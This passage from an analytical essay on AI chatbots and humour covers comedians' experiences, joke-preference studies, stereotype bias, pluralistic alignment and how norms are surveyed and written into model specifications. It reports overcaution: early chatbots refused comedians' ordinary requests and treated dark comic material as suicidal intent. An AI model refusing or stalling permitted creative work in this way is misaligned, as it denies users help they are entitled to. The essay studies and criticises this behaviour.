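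The comedians first spent about 45 minutes alone with a chatbot, trying to write material they would be comfortable presenting as comedy. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The online groups chose between that, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Google's Bard. Everyone then filled in questionnaires and joined an hour-long group discussion.

One questionnaire was the Creativity Support Index, which rates a tool from 0 to 100 on exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. Participants score twelve statements, two for each quality, then choose which quality matters more to them in each of 15 pairs, which gives more weight to the qualities they value. A score of 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre. The chatbots averaged 54.6 (standard deviation 18.1). The average was 50 in August and 60 with the December versions, but that difference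 was not statistically significant. Full-time stand-up comedians gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and dancers.

Most of the comedians enjoyed the session but were not proud of the resulting material. Six called it bland or generic, and one compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The chatbots were good for a quick first draft or the outline of a sketch, but the comedians generally had to supply the punchlines.

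The comedians also complained about moderation. When one asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, the chatbot responded with a statement about respect and inclusion, but it wrote another comedian a monologue from a white man's point of view. A comedian who wrote dark material said the chatbot treated the request as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Several wanted to decide for themselves what to cut, because part of writing a joke is trying the version that goes too far. Restrictions presumably meant to protect minorities made the tool less useful to comedians from those groups.

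Context was another difficulty. A comedian who switched to Indian languages still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Others said that a joke that works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh, and that a chatbot has no information about who is on stage or who is listening. Yet participants who wrote in languages other than English rated the chatbots higher on the index than those who wrote in English did.

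Mirowski and colleagues propose aligning models with particular communities instead of a single global standard. A community of comedians could agree on its values and acceptable language before adapting a model, or train one only on its members' feedback. This raises questions about who would control such a model and whom it might hurt. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest that comedians would remain answerable to their audiences.

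They also give a good argument against their own proposal. A comedian who uses a slur on stage may belong to the group it refers to, and can take the blame if the joke goes wrong. A model can do neither, so even that group might find its use of the word unacceptable. This is more of a problem for a model that performs than for one that drafts lines for a comedian. A model can at least joke about being a machine. In *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, some participants liked the comedy for those jokes, while others found that they grew monotonous.

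The study is good evidence of what these comedians wanted, but weaker evidence of how common the problems were. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness beforehand and asked about those subjects in the discussions. The participants' existing interest in AI may have made them kinder to the chatbots than other comedians would have been. The chatbots are also long out of date.

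### What newer models find funny

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with one of several cards, many of them obscene. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 the same sentences and the same ten cards that people had seen in online games, and asked for the funniest card. They ran each of 4,947 rounds twice, shuffling the cards before the second run.

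The five models rarely refused, failing to give a usable answer in fewer than 3 per cent of the 9,894 runs. This is very different from the comedians' experience in 2023, although picking a filthy card demands less of a model than writing one.

The models chose the same card as the human player in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Always picking the most popular card would have matched the player in only 19 per cent of rounds, and a program trained on players' choices matched them in 20 per cent. People's tastes in these jokes probably differ too much for anyone to score highly. The models agreed with one another more often, in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds. Some of that agreement has little to do with humour, since the models also tended to pick cards in certain positions in the list and on certain subjects.

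Four of the five models chose jokes about bodies and sex more often than people did, which doesn't suggest prudishness. Only GPT-5.2 tended to avoid jokes about sex. But all five chose fewer jokes than people did about identity (3 to 5 per cent of their choices, against 10 per cent of people's) and about politics and society (6 to 8 per cent, against 14). Jokes on these subjects can insult a whole group. The pattern fits the comedians' complaints, though the experiment can't show whether alignment training caused it.

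Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models shared the tastes of some groups of players more than others, comparing players by gender, race, politics and country, among other things. They found no sign of large differences, but with only 824 identifiable players, they could have missed smaller ones.

An older complaint is that models repeat the same jokes. *HumorGen* (2026), a paper on training models to write jokes, cites a 2023 finding that 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were versions of the same 25. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the problem persists. Of ten replies from a conventionally fine-tuned model to the request "Tell me a funny joke," three say that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, and four are about a chicken that goes to a séance to get to the other side. A training method designed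 to preserve variety produced jokes about a duck in a bar and an alligator in a vest, but not every reply was funny. One was a warning about squirrels that barely makes sense.

Developers can also get more varied jokes without retraining the model, by having it write as a range of invented people. In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes from ordinary prompting clustered around skeletons, atoms and snails in car dealerships, but they varied more when the model used these personas.

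The SemEval contest *MWAHAHA* (2025) made memorised jokes harder to use by requiring each joke to contain two rarely paired words or respond to a news headline. Entrants built programs to write the jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Anyone on the internet could vote for the funnier of two jokes, and the organisers ranked the programs with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes one entry, in which Claude and GPT-5 models listed associations and combined them into several jokes. A model trained on human preferences then helped to choose between them.

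The votes in the three languages were separate, so they don't show whether a joke that works in one culture would work in another. The voters also compared programs only with one another, so the ranking doesn't show whether people prefer these jokes to a comedian's. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which generated jokes matched human ones. That is compatible with the comedians' low opinion of chatbots, since a joke can be as good as most people's and still be no use to a professional.

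People often disagree about which joke is funnier. In *HumorGen*, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all chose the same joke in 31.7 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Automated judges agree with each other much more. *HumorRank* (2026) had two language models separately judge jokes by nine other models, and their rankings of those models disagreed on only two of the 36 possible pairs. Given how much models' preferences overlapped in the card game, this agreement is not strong evidence that people would agree with the rankings. On difficult pairs, however, *HumorRank* found that its judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

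### Stereotypes as a short cut

Some models avoid jokes about identity, while others readily make them. Dogra and colleagues collected 10,000 openings from Reddit jokes that relied on stereotypes. They kept only openings that were innocuous on their own and had six fairly small open models write new punchlines. A classifier labelled 55 per cent of the results stereotypical, and 59 per cent when the model imitated a famous comedian. Ordinary requests would probably produce a lower share, since these openings had already led to stereotypical jokes.

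Dogra and colleagues then scored the jokes with a program trained to predict Reddit users' votes. Average scores were up to 7 per cent higher for jokes with stereotypes than for jokes without. A developer who generates several jokes and keeps the one with the highest score would therefore tend to select stereotypes without meaning to. Limited evidence suggests that human readers also favour jokes with stereotypes. Among satirical headlines by GPT-4, 8 of the 39 that people found funny contained a stereotype (21 per cent), compared with 5 of the other 55 (9 per cent).

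Their figures for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful content, are harder to trust. One detector labelled 71 per cent of the jokes toxic, and another only 35 per cent. In the satire test, a model acting as judge also labelled about 82 per cent of the serious headlines toxic, before anyone had tried to make them funny.

Telling the models to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced the share of stereotypical jokes from 61 to 52 per cent in one model and from 61 to 44 per cent in another. The share labelled toxic fell by two percentage points or less. The instruction helped, but a developer could not rely on it alone. The comparison does not show whether the milder jokes were still funny.

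### Two opposite errors

A model asked for a joke can fail by writing one that hurts someone, or by refusing or writing something too bland to be funny. A person with a good sense of humour avoids both failures. The philosophical paper *Having a Sense of Humor as a Virtue* describes this trait as one that increases amusement but also restrains it when a joke is offensive, obscure or not funny.

Blocking more hurtful jokes tends to block more welcome ones too, because the same joke can amuse one person and hurt another. Suppose a joke about forgetfulness would amuse 70 of 100 retiring employees and hurt the other 30. A filter that checks only the words must either allow the joke for everyone, hurting 30 people, or block it for everyone, including the 70 who would have enjoyed it.

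More generally, let p be the share of people who would enjoy the joke, and suppose that hurting one person is as bad as depriving w people of a good joke. Blocking the joke is then better whenever w(1 − p) is greater than p. If p is 0.7, blocking is better for any w above about 2.3. Many people would set w higher than that for a leaving party, so a careful developer who knows nothing about the audience will block a joke that most recipients would like.

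More context can reduce both errors. If the model learns that this retiree always jokes about his memory, p might rise to 0.95, and blocking would make sense only if w were above 19. If it learns that he is retiring because of dementia, p falls close to zero. Asking the user one question can therefore help more here than making the filter stricter or looser.

Joke-writing systems often rely on general rules instead. The instructions in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), another contest entry, include "Non-offensive; avoid targeting people/groups". This rule is sensible when strangers vote on jokes about the news, but it would rule out teasing a named person. Soyal (2026) built an entry around benign violation theory. Its "Gatekeepers" check each joke for hate speech and excessive emotional intensity, and send it back for revision if it fails. Revision is better than refusal because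 the user still gets a joke, but these checks can't detect whether a mild-looking joke will hurt the person it is about.

Blandness may be a more common error than offence in contests like this one. Among the losing jokes in *HumorGen*, 69 per cent had a weak punchline, 65 per cent were clichés and 0.5 per cent were offensive. These figures provide little evidence about private requests, where the joke is about someone real. A joke can also be both bland and hurtful. At a retirement party, a stock joke about old people forgetting their glasses is stale and may still hurt the person retiring.

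### A retirement joke in four places

Suppose a user writes, "My colleague Tom retires on Friday. Can you write some jokes teasing him?" A reply with no teasing fails the request. McGraw and Warren cite research showing that people enjoy being teased more when the teasing is indirect, exaggerated and about something that matters little to how they see themselves. "Tom has been about to learn the new expenses system since 2009" would suit many retiring colleagues. "Tom is leaving so that he can forget things at home instead" is riskier because his memory may matter more to how he sees himself.

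The same request could arrive at four services. People might disagree slightly about what a competent person would do in each, since this is a matter of judgement.

If the request came through a comedy-writing tool, a good comedy writer would write plenty of jokes, some of them sharp. The user came for material and can throw away whatever goes too far, as the comedians in Edinburgh wanted to do. The writer would ask what Tom is known for, because a joke about his habits will be funnier than one about retirement in general, and might ask whether his family will be there. A lecture on workplace respect would be out of place. So would a joke that relied on contempt for Tom's ethnicity, unless the writer had a very good reason to think Tom would enjoy it.

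When an employer provides the assistant for its staff, the jokes may end up in a speech or an email to the whole office. A tactful colleague would still tease Tom about his spreadsheets, his parking or his trouble with the printer, but not about his age, health, looks or whether he wanted to leave. It would also help to know who is speaking, because Tom's deskmate of twenty years can say things about his timekeeping that would sound like a reprimand from his manager.

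The request is harder to interpret on a bereavement service. The user may be grieving and still have a speech to write by Friday, in which case a refusal would be unhelpful and a little insulting. Bereaved people joke too, and McGraw and Warren note that humour can help people cope with grief. But Tom may be the one who has lost somebody, and a cheerful line about all the time he will now have with his wife could hurt him badly. A good bereavement counsellor would say they were glad to help and, before offering any jokes, gently ask whether the jokes should avoid anything about Tom's situation or the user's.

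On a children's tutoring service, the word "colleague" suggests that a teacher or parent may be typing, but a child could also be writing a card for a member of the school staff. A competent tutor could help without knowing which. They would offer a few gentle jokes that a child could read aloud in front of Tom, perhaps with a pun or two, and avoid drink, sex and physical decline. If the user turned out to be a pupil, the tutor might suggest that they think of something funny Tom always says and try writing the next joke themselves.

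## Whose norms apply and how to find them out

A social norm belongs to a group, so a developer who wants a model to follow norms has to choose the group before looking for evidence. Even a small matter can involve several groups. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, in *Whose Norms?*, use the example of a guest in Japan who would rather keep their shoes on in the host's home. The guest has a preference, the guest's own country may have a custom, and the host's household has its own norm. Borah and colleagues count advice to follow the host's norm as correct. Few people would argue with that, but a chatbot's users come from thousands of groups, may have nothing in common except the app, and have no host whose norm they could follow.

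### One remark, two groups

An obvious shortcut is to ask many people and average their answers. Suppose a user shares a draft and the model replies, "This is terrible. Bin it." A researcher asks 100 people to rate how appropriate the reply is, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Sixty of them belong to a forum for professional comedy writers, who routinely insult one another's drafts, and they all rate it 8. The other forty belong to a forum for people writing their first poems, and they all rate it 1.

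| People asked | Comedy writers' rating | New poets' rating | Mean of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 comedy writers, 40 new poets | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 30 comedy writers, 70 new poets | 8 | 1 | 3.1 |

The mean is (60 × 8 + 40 × 1) / 100, or 5.2, which suggests that the reply is just about acceptable, though nobody in either group thinks so. That is 2.8 points below the comedy writers' rating and 4.2 above the poets'. The mean also depends on whom the researcher recruited. With 30 comedy writers and 70 poets, it falls to 3.1, on the inappropriate side of the scale, although neither forum's norms have changed.

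Preference training can go wrong in the same way. If the original 100 people choose between the blunt reply and a gentler one, and everyone picks the reply that suits their own forum, the blunt reply wins by 60 votes to 40. A model trained on those votes would learn to be blunt with the poets as well. Recording how much people disagree would reveal the problem, but the developer has to know which forum each vote came from to solve it.

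### Who would set which norms

Leibo and colleagues would keep the company that trains a general model responsible for basic safety, legal and ethical safeguards. Deployers and communities would take copies of the model and adapt the rest of its behavior to their own audience and purpose, much as the comedians in Edinburgh wanted. Two developers could start from the same model and make comedy-writing tools, one for a religiously conservative country and the other for a secular one. Someone who needed a technical-support assistant could start from a copy that another company had already adapted for that job.

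They also want these arrangements to be legitimate, meaning that weaker parties accept what more powerful ones do as appropriate. They list five conditions that may help:

- App makers and small communities can set and maintain their own norms.
- The model uses information about the situation, such as whether it is speaking in a comedy club or a home.
- It keeps learning as the culture changes.
- It learns what is appropriate from all its users, but does not apply what it learned from one person or context to another unless the two have something in common.
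- Developers disclose the norms they have deliberately built in, or the group whose culture the model follows.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to provide, since a company can publish its choices without developing new methods. Learning from every user is the riskiest. Some of Tay's users worked together to teach it to be offensive, and Tay had no way to judge whether they were credible. Leibo and colleagues suggest letting a model learn a new norm but not use it until the change has passed safety tests. The model would then lag a little behind its community, which seems a minor drawback.

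A forum's chatbot is a public good, because every member benefits when it behaves well, including those who never correct it. Too few members may therefore bother to correct it. Leibo and colleagues hope that competition will help, since users who dislike a community's chatbot can move to a community that suits them better. They concede that this works poorly where leaving means losing one's friends. It also works poorly for an employee who has to use whatever assistant the company provides.

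### When the community is extremist

Leibo and colleagues consider a hard case for their own view, in which an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. If communities may set their own norms, the company behind the original model needs a reason to stop this network. They think whether the company should step in is a serious question, and say the answer will depend on the circumstances and the law. They suggest that the people affected might help draft the policy, so that niche communities keep some freedom without doing what other people find intolerable.

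Holocaust denial is an easier example than they make it sound. It is false, and it is a crime in several countries, so a company that keeps responsibility for legal and ethical safeguards already has grounds to refuse. A religious forum whose chatbot tells wives to defer to their husbands would be a harder case. No fact settles whether that is acceptable, many of the forum's members may sincerely approve, and many outsiders would call it oppressive. Dividing the authority therefore reduces the number of moral judgements the company has to make but leaves it with the most difficult ones, because people disagree about which safeguards count as basic.

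It helps to ask who might be harmed. Comedy writers who insult one another have joined a forum where people do that, and they can leave, but the people an extremist network's chatbot abuses may never have joined the network. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that someone might program a personal assistant to use slurs in private, but that the wider group's norms apply once it talks to other people. They also suggest that communities which tolerate discrimination will struggle to attract new users. That may be true of most communities, but an extremist network could attract people because it tolerates discrimination.

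### One model for many views

*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems represent many people's values and views. It often focuses on a single model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. The invented examples below involve a user who asks whether it is rude to leave a party without saying goodbye.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Example |
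|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Some hosts feel slighted, others would rather not stop a conversation, and the size of the party matters |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone has specified | Told that the party is a small family dinner, it answers as that family would |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 70 per cent of people call it rude, so do 70 per cent of the model's answers |

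Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. It works well for answering questions about manners, provided someone can decide which answers are reasonable. It is less useful when the model has to show manners itself, because a reply can't be both blunt and gentle. Distributional pluralism would be worse for this purpose. If the model copied the 100 people in the earlier example, then about 60 per cent of the time it would tell a new poet to throw the poem away. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating or studying populations, and doubt that it suits customer support.

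Steerable pluralism is the most relevant to social norms, since a deployer could tell the model which forum it is on. But a model told only that its user is Japanese may fall back on stereotypes. A steered model may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that make decisions for organisations, found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Such models might disagree on unfamiliar cases.

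Leibo and colleagues object that pluralistic alignment still combines many people's preferences into a single choice. They would rather have many models under many authorities. They argue that if people can pick an AI that suits them, it matters much less whether any one model represents everybody. They also think social stability depends more on whether people accept how a choice was made than on how well it combines their preferences.

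The best reply is that making many adapted models still requires an original that can be adapted. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model tied too firmly to one perspective is of little use to people who don't share it. They also compared models before and after alignment training, using survey questions that people in several countries had answered. For one version of Llama 2, the distance between the model's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after training, where 0 would be a perfect match. The distance also rose for most of the other models. These models are now old, and a narrower spread of answers doesn't prove that a model is harder to steer, but it is a reason to test whether it is.

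A single system can also contain several communities' models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with models built for particular communities and another model summarises the results. Some services, such as a town council's assistant, have to serve everyone, because residents who dislike it can't switch to another council's. Leibo and colleagues are right that a clever compromise may not satisfy the people who lose by it, but that is a reason to let residents help choose it.

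Where people have to share one reply, Sorensen and colleagues propose making the method of combining their ratings explicit. If person i gives a reply the rating jᵢ, and there are n people, the reply's overall score is

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much weight the unhappiest people get. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary mean, which for "This is terrible. Bin it" is 5.2. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, about 3.5. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating, 1.

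Now suppose the comedy writers would rate a gentler reply 5 and the poets would rate it 8. Its score is between 5 and 6.2, depending on α, and is always higher than the blunt reply's. The blunt reply won the vote, so the winner depends on how opinions are combined. But neither method does as well as giving each forum its own reply, which everyone would rate 8.

### Norms that come with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI should be aligned with summed preferences. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A poetry tutor for beginners should be encouraging because that is part of teaching beginners, regardless of how many comedy writers were surveyed.

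Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values and the norms around them, and change them as they learn, so a preference from one setting is a poor guide to another. They also argue that raters in preference training are usually judging whether a reply is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions, rather than saying what they would personally enjoy. They conclude that developers are already training models to meet standards, and are using people's judgements as evidence of what the standards require.

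Adding up raters' judgements can give the wrong answer. An antisemitic trope will pass if most raters fail to recognise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't establish whether the model should write them, and copyright holders might deserve a veto.

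Giving a model a role doesn't remove the need to choose which group's norms it should follow. People in different countries expect different things of a doctor or a waiter, and teachers in the same school disagree about how bluntly to criticise. The role of a general-purpose chatbot is particularly vague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and respects other people's values too. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle specific choices such as whether to make a joke. Still, "Would a good tutor say this to a beginner?" is a better question for raters than "Do you like this reply?", because raters then know whose standard to apply.

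### Asking people to rate scenarios

Once a developer has chosen a group, the most direct way to learn its norms is to describe a behaviour to its members and ask how appropriate it is. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) did this with 25,422 people in 90 societies in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They paired each of 15 everyday behaviours with each of 10 situations to make 150 scenarios.

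Ratings can capture part of an implicit norm, because people only have to judge examples. But a survey covers only the examples a researcher thought of and could put into a few words. "Talking in a park" leaves out how loudly, to whom and about what, and much of tact depends on those details. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) instead compares people's and models' own written solutions to social dilemmas. The written solutions preserve more detail, although someone still has to write the dilemmas.

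A survey should also ask people both what they approve of and what they think others approve of, because the two can differ, as with the landlords and the unmarried couple.

Ratings of people's behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people want from a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Participants agreed on the most appropriate division whether a person or a language model was deciding, but overall they rated the model's decisions as less appropriate. Dividing money is very different from teasing a colleague, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that developers should ask people about the chatbot directly, especially for behaviour as personal as comforting someone.

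### Reading a community's records

Leibo and colleagues recommend learning from people's reactions to one another, and think records of moderators' decisions would be especially helpful. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used such records from Reddit's r/Jokes forum, covering 106,937 posts that moderators had removed and 184,774 that they had kept.

The study tested how much of the moderators' judgement could be put into words. Criteria stated in words scored 0.904 at separating removed jokes from kept ones, compared with 0.923 for a combined model. This result is impressive, but it shows little about implicit norms because moderators mostly enforce the forum's posted rules.

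In nine other communities, written criteria captured more of the moderators' judgement when the researchers fitted them to one community at a time. Pooling the communities had made their norms look harder to state than they were. Someone who pooled the records of the two writing forums would likewise find that bluntness is sometimes welcome and sometimes not, and might conclude that the norm is too subtle to put into words, even though each forum has a simple rule.

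Written rules can also hide differences in enforcement. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) built tables of the words and phrases that made removal more likely in different Reddit communities. Some communities tolerated language that others removed, even when they seemed to share a norm. The tables did about as well as less transparent moderation models at reproducing moderators' decisions. A table of phrases is easy to inspect, but it would be poor at detecting a politely worded insult that everyone in the forum recognises.

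Removals show only what a community forbids, but votes can help show which acceptable posts it likes best. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, researchers selected from each community ten posts whose replies had very different scores. Three people compared the popular replies with the unpopular ones and worked out what the community seemed to prefer. This is a good way to find norms that nobody has posted, but it again produces a list of stated rules, which leaves out whatever the three readers sensed but could not express.

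Who did the judging also matters. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which posts by drag queens often received high toxicity scores for words that their community uses playfully. A model trained on those scores would learn an outsider's norm.

The norms that people follow most reliably may leave the least evidence. If everyone in a bereavement forum knows not to ask how much the deceased left in their will, nobody asks, so moderators never have to remove the question. Records also leave out people who keep their opinions to themselves. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) acknowledges that moderators do more than remove content. A private word with a member may convey a norm better than a deletion.

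### Asking members to deliberate

A community can also discuss which norms it wants. In one system that Leibo and colleagues describe, participants write their opinions and a language model writes drafts of a statement for the whole group. The participants criticise and rank the drafts, and the model revises them. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred a model's consensus statements to those written by individuals.

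Ratings and records mostly show which norms a group has now, while deliberation gives members a chance to change them. For example, an office that always asks a woman to take the minutes might stop after a discussion.

Implicit norms are the main difficulty. A group could talk for hours without working out how close is too close to stand. People may also agree on "be respectful" but disagree about how it applies to particular examples. Asking them to judge specific replies during the discussion would reduce both problems. It would not help bring in the views of members who have no time to attend or who don't like to contradict more outspoken participants.

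### Asking a model to predict the ratings

All of this takes time, so it would help if a language model could already predict the answers. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this for the United States in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, giving about 40 ratings per scenario.

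In 2025, the researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating for each scenario five times, then averaged the estimates. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the actual average ratings, and GPT-5's explained 91 per cent. The researchers also compared each model's average error with how far each participant's own ratings were from the group's average. Participants had to give whole numbers, so the last column shows the result when the models' estimates were whole numbers too.

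| Model | Average error in points | People with a larger error | The same, in whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

This is strong evidence that models have learned a lot about American manners from text, but much weaker evidence that they understand manners better than people do, because the models were predicting an average while the people were giving their own ratings. In the example of the two forums, a program that answered 5.2 would score better than all 100 people without being able to work out how to reply to any of them. Each comedy writer would appear to be wrong by 2.8 points despite having reported their forum's norm perfectly.

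Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard rather than reporting their own taste. That seems reasonable for fighting in church, but less so for behavior that different groups of Americans judge by different standards. They suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average as well, which would make the comparison fairer.

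People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the model treated reading as a distraction. All four models also underrated mumbling at the cinema, perhaps because "mumble" sounds bad even where it is the considerate way to speak. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so agreement among several models should make a developer only a little more confident.

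### The same test in 90 societies

American norms are probably the easiest for models to learn, because models train on so much English text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey of 90 societies to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated each society's average rating for all 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

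All four models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, their estimated differences were 43 to 49 per cent as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from.

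These results are compatible with the high American scores. People almost everywhere accept laughing at a party and disapprove of laughing at a funeral, so a model could give every country the same ratings and still look accurate within each one. It would fail only at predicting how countries differ, which a deployer entering a new country needs to know.

Asking in the local language helped a little. Across 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it reduced the models' underestimation of the differences between societies by 22 to 69 per cent, depending on the model. The extra variation was not always accurate. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same survey in Arabic, and none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers in either English or Arabic.

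When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so the models seem to default to their own estimates of American norms. All four also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points. A model that overestimates disapproval might be too cautious in conversation, though this study didn't test that.

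The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70 per cent of a society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings made little difference, so the choice of sample probably doesn't explain the result. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about moral values after comparing models' estimates for 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped elsewhere, especially for the Middle East. A model can understate the differences between countries in general and still exaggerate a few that people often write about.

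### Why a good prediction is not good behaviour

Even a perfect estimate of the right group's norms wouldn't ensure an appropriate reply. The researchers told the models the situation, whereas in a conversation the model often has to work it out. A rating also applies to a type of behaviour, not particular words, so a model can know that teasing is acceptable at retirement parties and still write a joke that Tom won't enjoy. And a model may know a norm but break it because its training or instructions push it towards another reply.

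Norms often conflict too. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested models on norms for everyday physical tasks such as tidying and serving. Even the strongest models struggled when a norm was implicit, incompletely described, or in conflict with another.

Good behaviour also requires some idea of how people react when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions of these reactions with people's own answers. Open models greatly overestimated how often acquaintances would gossip about the violation, while people preferred restraint. A user who made a clumsy remark at work and asked such a model for advice might be led to believe that the whole office was talking about it.

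Predicted ratings are still useful as a quick first guess. A developer could use them to decide what to ask the new poets about, then show them complete conversations with several possible replies. The poets could choose the reply they would want from a good tutor without having to explain why. Their choices would capture some of the implicit norms that are missing from a list of rules or an average rating, at least for situations similar to the ones they saw.

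## Writing social norms down for a model

Suppose the new poets have shown a developer which replies they want from a tutor. The developer still has to convey this to the model, usually by writing it down first. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other companies publish model specifications, documents that state how their models should behave. Developers also use these documents in training, but mistakes can arise earlier, when someone words the norm. For example, "Be gentle with beginners" is hard to object to, but two sensible people could disagree about whether the same reply was gentle.

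### One norm, four ways to write it

A writer can express a norm as a fixed rule, a default that others may override, an example with a good reply and a bad one, or a general value that the model has to apply for itself. The table shows a norm about swearing written in each of these forms.

| Form | Example | What it handles well | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "Never swear." | Cases where the right answer hardly ever changes | It covers settings the writer never thought of | The model won't quote a line from a novel that a student is studying |
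| Default | "Don't swear unless the user or deployer wants you to." | Cases where most people want the same thing and the rest can ask for something else | People don't know they can change it, or the model mistakes a stray remark for permission | A user puts up with stiff replies for months, or the model swears at someone who only swore at a printer |
| Worked case | A request for rude rap lyrics, with one good reply and one bad one | Norms that people recognise but can't state | The model copies the wrong feature of the case | It swears in every song, including a lullaby |
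| General value | "Be considerate." | Situations nobody foresaw | The model's idea of "considerate" differs from the writer's | Similar requests get different treatment, and nobody can prove that any reply was wrong |

A fixed rule suits bomb instructions, but a fixed rule about swearing would often be wrong, whichever way it went.

The four forms also differ in how easily a developer can discover a mistake. A user who runs into a silly rule can quote it to the company. If a model applies "be considerate" badly, the user may only feel that something was wrong with the reply, and the company can answer that considerate people disagree about what is considerate.

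### Who can override what

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, combines all four forms. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. An instruction at a higher level overrides one below it. The third level is named for deployers, whom OpenAI calls "developers".

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't help anyone build a bomb |
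| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI and deployers | A deployer's instruction to argue one side of a political question |
| User | OpenAI, deployers and users, but only by saying so | Don't lie or flatter |
| Guideline | The same people, who need only give a hint | Sound professional and avoid swearing |

The gap between the bottom two levels matters most for manners. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear even if the user didn't mention swearing. OpenAI put as many instructions as it could at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) adds the example of a user who asks for a roast, meaning a round of comic insults. The request generally outranks a low-level policy against abuse, so the model should write the roast.

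Truthfulness and objectivity are a level higher because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". A chatty message is good evidence that the user wants a chatty reply, but not that they want to hear something false.

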